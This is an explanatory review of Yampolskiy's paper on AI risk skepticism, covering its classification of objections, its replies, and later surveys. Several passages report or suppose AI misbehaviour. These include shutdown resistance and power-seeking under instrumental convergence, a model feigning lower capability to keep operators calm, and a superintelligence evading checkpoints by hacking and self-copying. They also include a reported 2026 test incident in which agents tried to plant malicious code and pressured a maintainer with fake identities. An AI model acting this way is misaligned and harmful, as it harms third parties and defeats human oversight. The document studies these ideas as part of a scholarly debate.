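# Yampolskiy's "AI Risk Skepticism": its classification of objections and its charge of denialism

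## What is the paper, and where did it come from?

*AI Risk Skepticism* is a 2021 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy about people who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous. Yampolskiy sorts their objections into six categories, replies briefly to most of them, discusses why people hold such doubts, and compares some doubters with people who deny climate change. He teaches at the University of Louisville in Kentucky and was among the first researchers to work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. He opposes developing AI far more capable than humans because he believes nobody could control it.

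Yampolskiy uses "AI risk" to mean all harm from AI, from discrimination by software already in use to human extinction. Someone can worry a lot about one and hardly at all about the other, so "doubting AI risk" can mean quite different things.

Most of the objections concern systems that did not exist when Yampolskiy wrote. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) contrasts AGI, which would be able to handle domains that were new to it, with "narrow" AI, which performs well only in particular domains such as chess or arithmetic. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than humans in all major respects.

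An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Definitions vary. Sotala and Yampolskiy reserve the term for extinction and use "catastrophic" for serious global harm that kills ten million people or more, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also includes the permanent disempowerment of humanity. There is no standard method for estimating the probability of such outcomes, and the published figures are personal judgments that vary widely. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) reports Yampolskiy's estimate as 99% and that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, as effectively zero.

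### Publication and title

Yampolskiy posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 2 May 2021 and had posted a third version by July. Springer published it in 2022 in the proceedings of the 2021 conference Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence, edited by Vincent Müller. In February 2023, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy posted a longer sequel, *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*.

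The paper seems to have had a harsher title at some point, "AI Risk Denialism". Field cites it under that title, with the year 2021 and a link to its record in PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers. The record's short code ends in the initials of the harsher title, which do not fit the published one. This is good evidence that the paper circulated under both names. A natural guess is that the harsher title belonged to an early draft, but the evidence does not establish which name came first. In the published paper, Yampolskiy still uses the phrase when he discusses how to reduce "AI risk denialism" among researchers.

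### Earlier lists of objections

Yampolskiy's list of objections has an early precedent in the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which went through nine objections to the idea that a machine could think, from a theological one to an argument from extrasensory perception. Turing hardly discussed danger, but several of his entries return in Yampolskiy's list. One is Ada Lovelace's remark that a computer can do only what people know how to order it to do. Another is the "heads in the sand" objection, which says that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope they are impossible. Turing thought this too flimsy to need refutation, and Yampolskiy simply repeats his verdict.

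The AI profession gave its own opinion on long-term dangers in 2009, through a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Eric Horvitz, then the AAAI's president, had set up the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its purpose, according to Horvitz and Selman (2009) in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, was to reflect on the societal aspects of advances in machine intelligence. The panel suggested that researchers tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". The AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* page lists 25 participants, including Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who both later became prominent critics of warnings about superintelligence.

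In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled a general feeling on the panel that developments in AI called for careful study but no urgent action. The warnings came from outside the field, he said, and AI researchers found them alarmist. He added that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. The panel's opinion is therefore decent evidence of what leading researchers thought in 2009, but rather poor evidence that they had lasting reasons for thinking it.

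Yampolskiy's first treatment of the doubters was mild. It appeared in a December 2014 survey he wrote with Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They summed up the panel's finding as "overall skepticism about AGI risk" and put similar objections under "Do nothing", one of many possible responses to AGI. Some of the writers they cite there think AGI is too remote to deserve attention. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, for instance, regards ethical concern as a scarce resource that people should not use on unlikely futures. Others expect AGI but see little danger in it, or think superintelligence is impossible.

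They reply with a comparison to asteroids. If an impact large enough to threaten civilization occurs once in 100,000 years, the chance of one in the next century is about 0.1%, and people still consider the problem worth studying. Sotala and Yampolskiy judge AGI considerably more likely than that to arrive within a century. They use the comparison only to argue for research, and it leaves open how much money or effort that research deserves. They also concede that doing nothing could be reasonable if AGI seemed extremely unlikely in the near term, or if the available countermeasures were premature or too expensive.

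A year later, Yampolskiy's tone had changed. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) classifies the ways an AI system could become dangerous, and it calls critics of AI safety research "AI risk deniers". He presents these critics as arguing that the supposed dangers are side effects of how engineers happen to build a system and may never appear. He answers that this cannot be true of a system someone builds to do harm. That answer is sound, and it gives a reason to study malicious AI as a branch of cybersecurity, but someone can accept it and still doubt that well-intentioned developers will cause a catastrophe by accident.

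In 2016 the disagreement moved into *MIT Technology Review*. Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had asked fellows of the AAAI when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* page records 80 answers, a response rate of 41%. None of the respondents expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never come.

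Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. He mainly criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had drawn much public attention to the subject.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a survey question about timing. Russell had taken the survey himself and answered "more than 25 years". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe and Russell pointed instead to Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, which included a question about harm. By their account, more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni answered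 that scientists should assess such risks using data, and apologized for having quoted an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, since a person can consistently think that superintelligence is far off and that it may be disastrous. Etzioni's figures do matter for the more modest question of how urgent the problem looked to experts at the time. Of his 80 respondents, 74 expected no superintelligence within 25 years.

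In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell sorts the replies he kept meeting into denial (superintelligence is impossible, or too distant to worry about), deflection (nobody can control research anyway) and quick fixes (we can switch the machine off). In an article he drew from the book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he criticizes Etzioni and Ng by name, a decade after they sat on the AAAI panel. He also suspects that AI researchers began to call superhuman AI impossible out of tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against what looked like an attack.

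Yampolskiy borrows a good deal from Russell. He quotes the observation in Russell's book that "a kind of denialism is emerging" among AI researchers, and he reprints several remarks that Russell expected their speakers to regret, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic but have not taken over the world.

### The argument and its three labels

Yampolskiy begins the paper by distinguishing kinds of skeptic and suggesting causes for their views. He then lists their objections with his replies, proposes countermeasures, and ends with policy recommendations.

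Yampolskiy first introduces three labels. An AI risk skeptic doubts that superintelligence is likely to be dangerous, that the harm would be severe, or that safety research is worth doing. LeCun is an example, because he holds that AI systems will have no drive to preserve themselves or gain power unless engineers build in such drives. An AI risk denier rejects any concern about AI, even about systems already in use. Someone who called all regulation of AI absurd on the grounds that machine learning is only statistics would come close to this. An AI safety skeptic accepts the risk but doubts that anyone can make AI safe.

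Yampolskiy is himself a fair example of a safety skeptic. Under the objection "AI can't be safe", he cites work arguing that it is impossible to contain an AI system, verify its software or give it a reliable morality, including his own papers on two of these three topics. But he rejects the conclusion that safety research is a waste of effort. He thinks that whether the problem has a solution is one of the most important open questions in the field, and that giving up would guarantee failure.

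The distinction between skeptics and deniers is sensible. A denier sees no cause for concern in any system now in use, and so has to explain away a record that anyone can inspect. A skeptic doubts the dangers of superintelligence, and has only arguments to answer because superintelligence has no record yet. But Yampolskiy does not apply the distinction consistently. The critics of safety research whom he called deniers in 2015 would count as skeptics under his 2021 definitions. When he discusses countermeasures, he again uses "denialism" in connection with researchers who are merely unconvinced about the dangers of future AI.

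The list of objections takes up the largest part of the paper. Most replies are only a sentence or two long, and Yampolskiy dismisses some arguments without describing them because he considers them too weak. He also leaves about 25 further objections for later work, not all of them trivial. One is the argument by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell had already replied to this argument at some length.

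Yampolskiy's section on countermeasures chiefly recommends education and placing the burden of proof on developers. He ends the paper by suggesting that society consider a temporary moratorium on AGI research, like the one on human cloning, while other AI research continues. He would also like more money for safety work, a regulator for algorithms modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, and perhaps a government mark reading "Safe AI Inside" for certified devices. He adds that juries of scientists from other fields might judge particular claims, because safety researchers have biases too. In the acknowledgments he includes himself, noting that as a safety researcher he stands to gain if the field flourishes.

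Yampolskiy acknowledges that he does not restate most of what he calls the "overwhelming evidence" for AI risk, since his subject is skepticism about it, and that he does not attempt a full rebuttal of every objection. Both limits are reasonable for a short survey. But he also asserts that the legitimacy of the risk is "undeniable" and that a sharp mind will find it difficult to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. An undecided reader has to go to that literature to find out whether he is right.

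## Which objections does it list, and how good are its replies?

Yampolskiy sorts 35 named objections and a remainder into six categories. The table shortens the objections and his replies. He gives no real reply to five of the objections.

| Category | Objection | Yampolskiy's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Superintelligence is too far off | Safety work may take even longer, and superintelligence may come early |
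| | Progress will be gradual, so we will have time | Nobody knows the speed, so prepare for the worst case |
| | No obvious path leads from current AI to AGI | Then we need all the time we can get, and larger models keep improving |
| | Short-term AI concerns matter more than AGI | *No real reply* |
| | Something else is more important | Safe superintelligence could solve the other problems too |
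| Technical | AI does not exist, only statistics | Crime is only brain chemistry, and we still punish it |
| | Superintelligence is impossible | Even a tiny chance counts when the stakes are infinite |
| | Self-improvement is impossible | Limits do not matter if they lie above human level |
| | AI cannot be conscious | Danger does not require consciousness |
| | AI can be just a tool | Tools shade into agents as they gain abilities |
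| | We can always just turn it off | Nobody can simply turn off computer viruses |
| | We can reprogram it | That is as hard as turning it off |
| | AI has no body, so it cannot hurt us | It can use hired help, digital money or DNA synthesis |
| | A capable AI will not make dumb mistakes | A powerful optimizer can still have the wrong goals |
| | Superintelligence would probably not be catastrophic | *No real reply*, only a pointer to another paper |
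| | Self-preservation has to be programmed in | Research indicates that such drives appear anyway |
| | The market selects AI that does what people mean | Most software is poor despite the market |
| | AI cannot generate novel plans | Existing systems already do |
| AI safety | AI safety work is impossible today | Researchers have already published plenty |
| | AI cannot be safe | That is an open question, and we have to try |
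| | Doubt about particular risks | *No real reply*, only a call for research |
| | Doubt about particular safety methods | Companies may be running down their rivals' methods |
| | Doubt about research on impossibility results | It is no argument against work on AI risk in general |
| Ethical | Superintelligence will be benevolent | Intelligence does not imply good goals |
| | Let the smarter beings win | Most people do not want that |
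| | Let's gamble on getting a harmless AI | The stakes are too high |
| | Malevolent AI is no worse than malevolent humans | A more capable attacker is harder to defeat |
| Biased | Safety researchers do not write code | One can understand bioweapons without working in a lab |
| | Most AI researchers are not worried | That misreports them, and facts do not depend on votes |
| | Media hype discredits the subject | Military AI is a serious problem even if Terminators are not |
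| | Keep it quiet, or funding will suffer | *No real reply* |
| | Safety work slows research down | Software firms neglect security for the same reason |
| | Heads in the sand | *No real reply*, only Turing's dismissal |
| Miscellaneous | Ordinary research will solve it automatically | Nobody has ever completely solved cybersecurity |
| | Regulation will prevent problems | Laws against hacking, viruses and spam have worked poorly |
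| | Other arguments | Too weak to describe |

The most serious gap is the lack of a separate reply to the objection about short-term concerns. Many critics hold that biased algorithms, unemployment and opaque software deserve attention before systems that may not exist for decades. Yampolskiy describes this view and notes only that it resembles "something else is more important". His reply to that objection, that a superintelligence might one day solve humanity's problems, works less well here because it is little help to someone whom a biased program has just turned down for a job.

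### What the replies can prove

Most of the replies rely on a factual counterexample, an appeal to caution, a comparison with insecure software, or a suspicion about motives.

Counterexamples are the most effective replies, because many of the objections claim that something cannot happen. A single AI system that generates a novel plan refutes "AI can't generate novel plans". But most of the disagreement about AI risk is about how likely something is, and a counterexample shows only that it is possible.

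Appeals to caution, such as the argument that we should prepare for a sudden takeoff because nobody knows how quickly AI will advance, can justify some preparation without showing that the danger is real. How much preparation they justify depends on the probability of harm and the cost of preventing it, and Yampolskiy doesn't estimate either.

The comparison with software is good evidence that commercial pressure does not reliably produce sound products, but weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. People have lived with viruses, spam and data breaches for decades, so a reader could use the same history to predict that AI failures will be frequent and expensive but that society will survive them.

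The replies that question motives are the weakest. Yampolskiy says we should dismiss a company's doubts about a competitor's safety methods when the company raises them to promote its own. But the company may still be right that the competitor's methods do not work.

A few replies draw a distinction instead, and some of these are among his best. One, for example, is that whether a system has experiences has no bearing on what it can do. He is less careful with the idea that superintelligence would be benevolent. He says Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, "directly" demonstrates the opposite. But the thesis itself needs an argument, and one of the two works he cites here is a paper he co-wrote about an AGI that violates it.

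Yampolskiy also puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show that their AI will be safe no matter what it can do, how it is used or how long it is in service. He admits that this is a very high standard and compares it to proving that a pit bull is safe to everyone. He writes that the best we can hope for is to show "some non-zero probability of safe behavior".

Requiring developers to show that AI is safe has a precedent in drug regulation, where companies must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. Such a rule determines what developers may do while the evidence is incomplete, but it doesn't establish whether AI is dangerous. Yampolskiy's version also has no workable threshold, because no developer could prove safety under all conditions, and almost any system would pass a test that required only a non-zero probability of being safe.

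Yampolskiy also invokes a strong form of the precautionary principle, which calls for preventive measures even when the harm is unlikely and the causal link weak. But the principle can also be used to argue against delay. If safe superintelligence could remove other threats to humanity's survival, as he believes, then delaying it also risks serious harm. Choosing between the two risks requires at least rough estimates of their probabilities.

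### "Too far" and "impossible"

Yampolskiy answers the objection that superintelligence is centuries away by arguing that safety methods may take even longer to develop and that superintelligence may arrive early. Both points are sound if early work is useful. Michael Littman, a computer scientist quoted in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's 2023 survey, doubts that it is. He compares designing safety mechanisms for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars.

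Yampolskiy answered in 2021 that researchers, particularly he himself, had already published a good deal of safety work. The existence of these papers doesn't address Littman's doubt about whether such work would help. The 2023 survey has a better answer, which is that AI systems already act in the world, so researchers can work on the safety of those systems and build on what they learn.

The reply to "superintelligence is impossible" is the weakest of the important ones. Yampolskiy observes that most people who hold this view allow a very small probability that they are wrong. He writes that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe", seems to count against the skeptic.

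The calculation multiplies the probability of an outcome by what is at stake. If the stakes are infinite, even a one-in-a-billion chance gives an infinite result, which outweighs any finite loss. A chance of one in a trillion or one in two gives the same result, so the probability makes no difference. The same reasoning would oblige us to build superintelligence as fast as possible if there were a one-in-a-billion chance that only superintelligence could save humanity.

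If the stakes are finite, say 8 billion lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all means 8 expected deaths, a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000, and a 1% chance means 80 million. Eight expected deaths would justify very little spending, while 80 million would justify an enormous effort, so the skeptic and the worrier are back to arguing about the probability.

If future generations bring the number of lives at stake to a million times today's population, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all amounts to 8 million expected deaths. That is a respectable argument for taking small risks seriously, but it depends on how much weight future people should get and still needs an estimate of the probability.

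An early commenter on the preprint called Yampolskiy's reply a Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes belief in God the better bet. The commenter added that the universe cannot have infinite value because it will end in heat death, with no usable energy left. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy repeat the reply in 2023, although their footnotes call Pascal's Wager weak and unconvincing.

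Yampolskiy could have given a better reply to the claim that superintelligence is impossible. Under "self-improvement is impossible", he points out that limits on intelligence are not reassuring if they lie above the human level. Anyone who calls superintelligence impossible therefore has to explain why the limit would be so close to human ability.

### Off switches and survival drives

Yampolskiy answers the objection "we can always just turn it off" by pointing to computer viruses, which he regards as malevolent AI of very low ability. Unplugging one computer does not stop a virus, because copies of it run on many others. The comparison is apt for an AI system that has already spread, but less so for a large model that needs specialized hardware and runs in a data center whose operators have noticed a problem.

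*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats the off switch as part of a larger argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it get hold of weapons of mass destruction and then fail to shut it down. Humans could intervene at each of these points, which makes this a much stronger objection than one that depends on the switch alone.

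Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists would work. Such a system would by definition be far better than humans at planning and persuasion, so it could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks and store backup copies of itself. They consider the decision whether to build it a more promising checkpoint, but developers would have to recognize the danger in time and cooperate. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined.

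Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's case against the later checkpoints assumes a system vastly superior to us. Developers may well build weaker systems first, and an off switch is more likely to work on those, so it matters whether the weaker systems would give any warning. The paper quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who suggests that they might not, because a system that predicted its operators would shut it down if they became nervous would try to keep them calm, and might pretend to be less capable than it was.

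LeCun questions whether a machine would resist shutdown. He thinks the drives for survival and power come from evolution, and that engineers have no reason to copy them. Yampolskiy replies in one sentence, citing the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*.

Suppose a robot's goal is to fetch coffee. It cannot do that if someone switches it off, so if it plans ahead, it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. More resources would also help with almost any goal. This is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources.

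LeCun knew this argument, and the coffee robot is his own example. He answered that engineers brilliant enough to build such a robot would have to be extremely careless to leave out obvious safeguards. Yampolskiy quotes this answer and then replies as if LeCun had overlooked the research. Omohundro's reasoning does show that a survival drive could appear without anyone programming it in, at least in a system that plans ahead, understands what shutdown means and has some way to prevent it. It doesn't show whether safeguards would work, and Yampolskiy leaves that question unanswered.

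The 2023 survey covers more of the criticism of Omohundro. For instance, a system with limited time may settle for a good-enough result instead of gathering resources, and a very capable agent may still not know everything that threatens it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that if one proposed drive turns out to be wrong, another could lead to the same danger. That may be true, but on this view no finding about drives could count against their conclusion.

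### "AI can't be safe"

Yampolskiy agrees with much of the objection that AI cannot be made safe and rejects only its conclusion that safety research is wasted. The objection is an odd one to include in a list of skeptical arguments, because someone who holds it accepts the danger and doubts only the value of safety research. If that person is right, the natural conclusion is to stop building advanced AI.

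The impossibility results also don't establish the conclusion. A proof that no method can verify every possible program leaves open whether engineers can make one particular system reliable enough to use. Yampolskiy partly concedes this in another entry, where he allows that theoretical impossibility results may not cause problems in practice, or may cause milder ones than predicted.

### What events have changed

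Three of the objections, including "too far", look weaker now than in 2021. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 2% before OpenAI's o3 model to 40.7%.

Forecasters had expected most of this. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, for instance, was 40%, although they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points. Benchmarks do not measure how far away superintelligence is, but progress this fast makes it hard to be confident that it is centuries away.

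The objection that "AI can't generate novel plans" has fared worse. In 2022 DeepMind presented AlphaTensor, an AI system that found new ways of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. For some sizes of matrix, its methods needed fewer multiplications than any known before, although mathematicians had been looking for faster methods since Volker Strassen found one in 1969. Lovelace's remark about machines that only follow orders does not fit a system that finds methods its builders did not know. But planning in the world differs from mathematics because other people can interfere.

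In July 2026, tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models, weakened the objection that AI has no body. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the AI agents had access to the open internet, and some of their safety filters were off. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer.

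The programmer Simon Willison quotes the technical report, which lists 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 test runs. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 chose the attack to solve its assigned exercise. AISI was uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people, and in October published a follow-up on why the model had pursued the attack.

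The incident is also relevant to LeCun's argument. Mythos 5 pressured strangers without being told to, as a means to an assigned goal. This is the pattern Omohundro described, although the goal had nothing to do with survival. AISI had deliberately relaxed the safeguards, so the incident was a poor test of LeCun's confidence in them.

Four other incidents, which Anthropic investigated, are more relevant to that confidence. Testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. LeCun thought only extreme carelessness would leave out obvious safeguards, but here an ordinary setup error removed one.

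Refuting these objections doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. Each one, if true, would have ruled out a catastrophe or postponed it for a long time. Even without them, a catastrophe would happen only if a system pursued something harmful, got past its safeguards and prevailed against people trying to stop it.

Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, also argues that doomsday scenarios need a long series of steps, and that a failure at any one prevents the disaster. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is 33%. If each has a 30% chance, it is about 0.2%.

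Yampolskiy quotes Shermer as an example of a professional skeptic but leaves Shermer's argument out of his list of 35 objections. His best answer to it is in his introduction, where he says that countless pathways lead to dangerous AI, so blocking one leaves the others open. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply to Shermer directly, but mainly by pointing out that AI is already harmful, which doesn't address doubts about extinction.

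### The classification and its successors

Shermer's argument would not have fitted neatly into any of the six categories, which are not all based on the same criterion. Most are named after a subject, such as ethics or technology, but "Biased" describes a fault in the person who objects, so using it as a category prejudges the objection. The claim that safety work slows research down is about a drawback of that work and could easily go under priorities. Whether safety researchers need to write code and how much weight to give majority opinion among AI researchers are both questions about expertise.

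Several of the listed objections overlap. Yampolskiy notes that "no obvious path to AGI" resembles "too far", and that reprogramming an AI amounts to switching it off. The belief that superintelligence will be benevolent is listed under ethics, although it is a prediction about how machines will behave. The list is a useful inventory, but the number of entries doesn't measure how many independent arguments the skeptics have.

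Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy replaced the six categories with nine types of mistaken thinking and a miscellaneous group. The nine are illusions about time, treating uncertainty as reassurance, putting something else first, declaring things impossible, trusting in human control, giving up or relying on faith, claiming that only humans can have certain abilities, gatekeeping, and using history to predict an unprecedented future.

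This scheme usefully groups objections that share a pattern of reasoning. "AI will never be creative" and "AI will never have common sense" may well fail for the same reason. But every category now presupposes an error. Some of the errors are also hard for either side to avoid. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reject predictions based on past technology, yet they rely heavily on past exponential growth themselves. They are also inconsistent about motives. They set out to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later write that they cannot in good faith judge whether any skeptic has a hidden agenda.

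Swoboda and colleagues discuss only three objections, far fewer than Yampolskiy, but they handle each one better. They state each objection as premises and a conclusion, in the most plausible form they can find, and then test the premises. Besides the objection about checkpoints, they examine what they call the Argument from Human Frailty, which holds that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness or malice, that we have good reason to reduce those failings anyway, and that we therefore need not spend much on AI takeover scenarios.

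They reply that we could do both, and that studying takeover scenarios may be necessary to learn which failings matter. They also point out that if every mistake in building AI counts as human frailty, the argument is trivially true.

Their remaining objection, the Distraction Argument, is a sharper version of an objection Yampolskiy left unanswered, the one about short-term concerns. It claims that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, and shifts the attention of companies and politicians from present harms to the future. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it distracts anyone.

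They find little support. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. They concede that some trade-offs are possible, for example in which safety measures to put first.

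This is good evidence that concern about extinction has not crowded out concern about present harms. It is weaker evidence that there was no distraction at all, because attention to present harms might have grown faster without the concern about extinction. It also does not address the narrower objection about how the next dollar of research money is spent.

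## Do people doubt AI risk for the reasons the paper gives?

Before he answers the objections, Yampolskiy describes six kinds of people who raise them. The first are non-experts, a group in which he includes web developers, psychologists and "professional atheists". He argues that we ignore lawyers' opinions on cancer but listen to outsiders' opinions on AI safety. The second are experts in the wrong field. Most AI researchers do not work on safety and may not be experts in it, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits.

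The third kind are professional skeptics such as Shermer, whose job disposes them to question everything. The fourth have not read the literature on AI risk, and the fifth know only weak versions of the argument. The sixth have a conflict of interest or a bias. Yampolskiy mentions the careers, funding and stock options that depend on unhindered AI development, and he compares the industry with tobacco companies. He also suspects optimism bias, confirmation bias and hurt pride. He takes the last of these from Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks and thinks some people reject the prospect of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth.

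Yampolskiy insists that skeptics are smart, ethical and "otherwise wonderful people", but he gives no data on how many of them fit each description. Lack of expertise is a reason to trust someone's opinion less, but it is also a poor explanation of doubt, because a non-expert can overestimate a danger as easily as underestimate it. The public does not seem especially skeptical either. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

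### The remedy

If doubt comes mainly from ignorance, education is the obvious remedy, and Yampolskiy thinks it may be the only one. This is why he claims that an intelligent person can hardly study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. The 2009 AAAI panel had also recommended education, but to reassure the public, so each side apparently expects the other to change its mind once it knows more.

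For general audiences, Yampolskiy repeats six pieces of advice from a 2016 survey of communication strategies by Ben Garfinkel, Allan Dafoe and a colleague. Speakers should let people think the subject through for themselves while stressing that it is technical, cite credible figures such as Stephen Hawking, and compare AI with earlier technologies such as nuclear energy. They should usually avoid science fiction, and they should not describe disasters too vividly or talk only in abstractions.

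Yampolskiy also borrows from Baum a list of measures against misinformation. Some are educational, such as warning people about false claims before they encounter them. Others, such as damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation or making new legal rules, put pressure on people and could change what they say about AI risk without changing what they believe. Yampolskiy's proposals for a moratorium on AGI research and for safety certificates don't depend on convincing the skeptics, as long as governments are convinced.

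### Reception and use

Few people have engaged seriously with the paper. One early reader, who announced the preprint on an online forum, thought it offered little new to people who knew the field but was useful as a list of citations. Another doubted that the list was useful, because they thought the citations might be as slanted as the rhetoric.

Later scholars have mostly borrowed the paper's vocabulary. Swoboda and colleagues take the term "AI risk skepticism" from its 2023 sequel. They also say that hardly any scholarly publications develop the skeptical position rigorously, and name a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. This makes it harder to blame skeptics for knowing only weak arguments, since the academic debate that would have improved both sides' arguments has barely taken place.

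Field made more use of the paper, in a survey of what AI experts believed and how much they knew about safety research. Respondents rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Field drew the statements from interviews with AI researchers, then sorted them under two headings from Yampolskiy's classification, "priority" and "technical", with a third group for the rest. The survey therefore provides some evidence about the causes of skepticism, but it does not test whether the classification is a good one.

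### Do skeptics know less?

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Of the participants, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. Someone who holds both needs less correcting than Yampolskiy assumes in his remedy.

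Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence "well" or "a fair amount", while 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the term.) This is good evidence for Yampolskiy's observation that expertise in AI differs from expertise in AI safety.

Field's survey is weaker evidence that a lack of expertise causes the doubt. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Squaring that correlation gives about 0.05, so familiarity with the term statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion, although Field describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong.

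The causation may also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it. The survey's safety researchers are a clear example. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the statement that risks are overstated at 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 among academics. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from the fellowship program that funded the survey. But because they were well read and very worried, even a group this small could account for much of such a weak correlation.

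Respondents may also know the idea without knowing the term. Most were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. LeCun, by contrast, knows the argument well and rejects it. The safety researchers were also somewhat less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, so a skeptic could conclude just as hastily that worry comes from not knowing how AI works.

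Nine out of ten people did not answer the survey, and Field acknowledges that those who did may have been unusually interested in AI safety. Field also gives an email address at Yampolskiy's university. This is no evidence that Yampolskiy was involved, since the acknowledgments name a mentor at the University of Denver and do not mention him. But the most substantial use of his paper by someone else may have come from someone at his university.

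### Does learning more change people's minds?

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed arguments and counterarguments for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Before and after the event, they asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

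Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people did not change their answer, and newcomers to the subject were the most likely to raise theirs.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
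| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This supports using education to reach newcomers. But before the event, people who knew little about the subject gave about the same estimates as people who knew a lot, so lack of knowledge was not associated with doubt in this audience. Afterwards, the people less familiar with the subject were more worried than those who knew it well. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show a trend.

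The study has serious limits. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, there was no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Newcomers gained the most confidence in their answers, but a good advocate might produce that effect in an hour whether or not the case was sound. A talk by LeCun to the same people would have been an interesting comparison.

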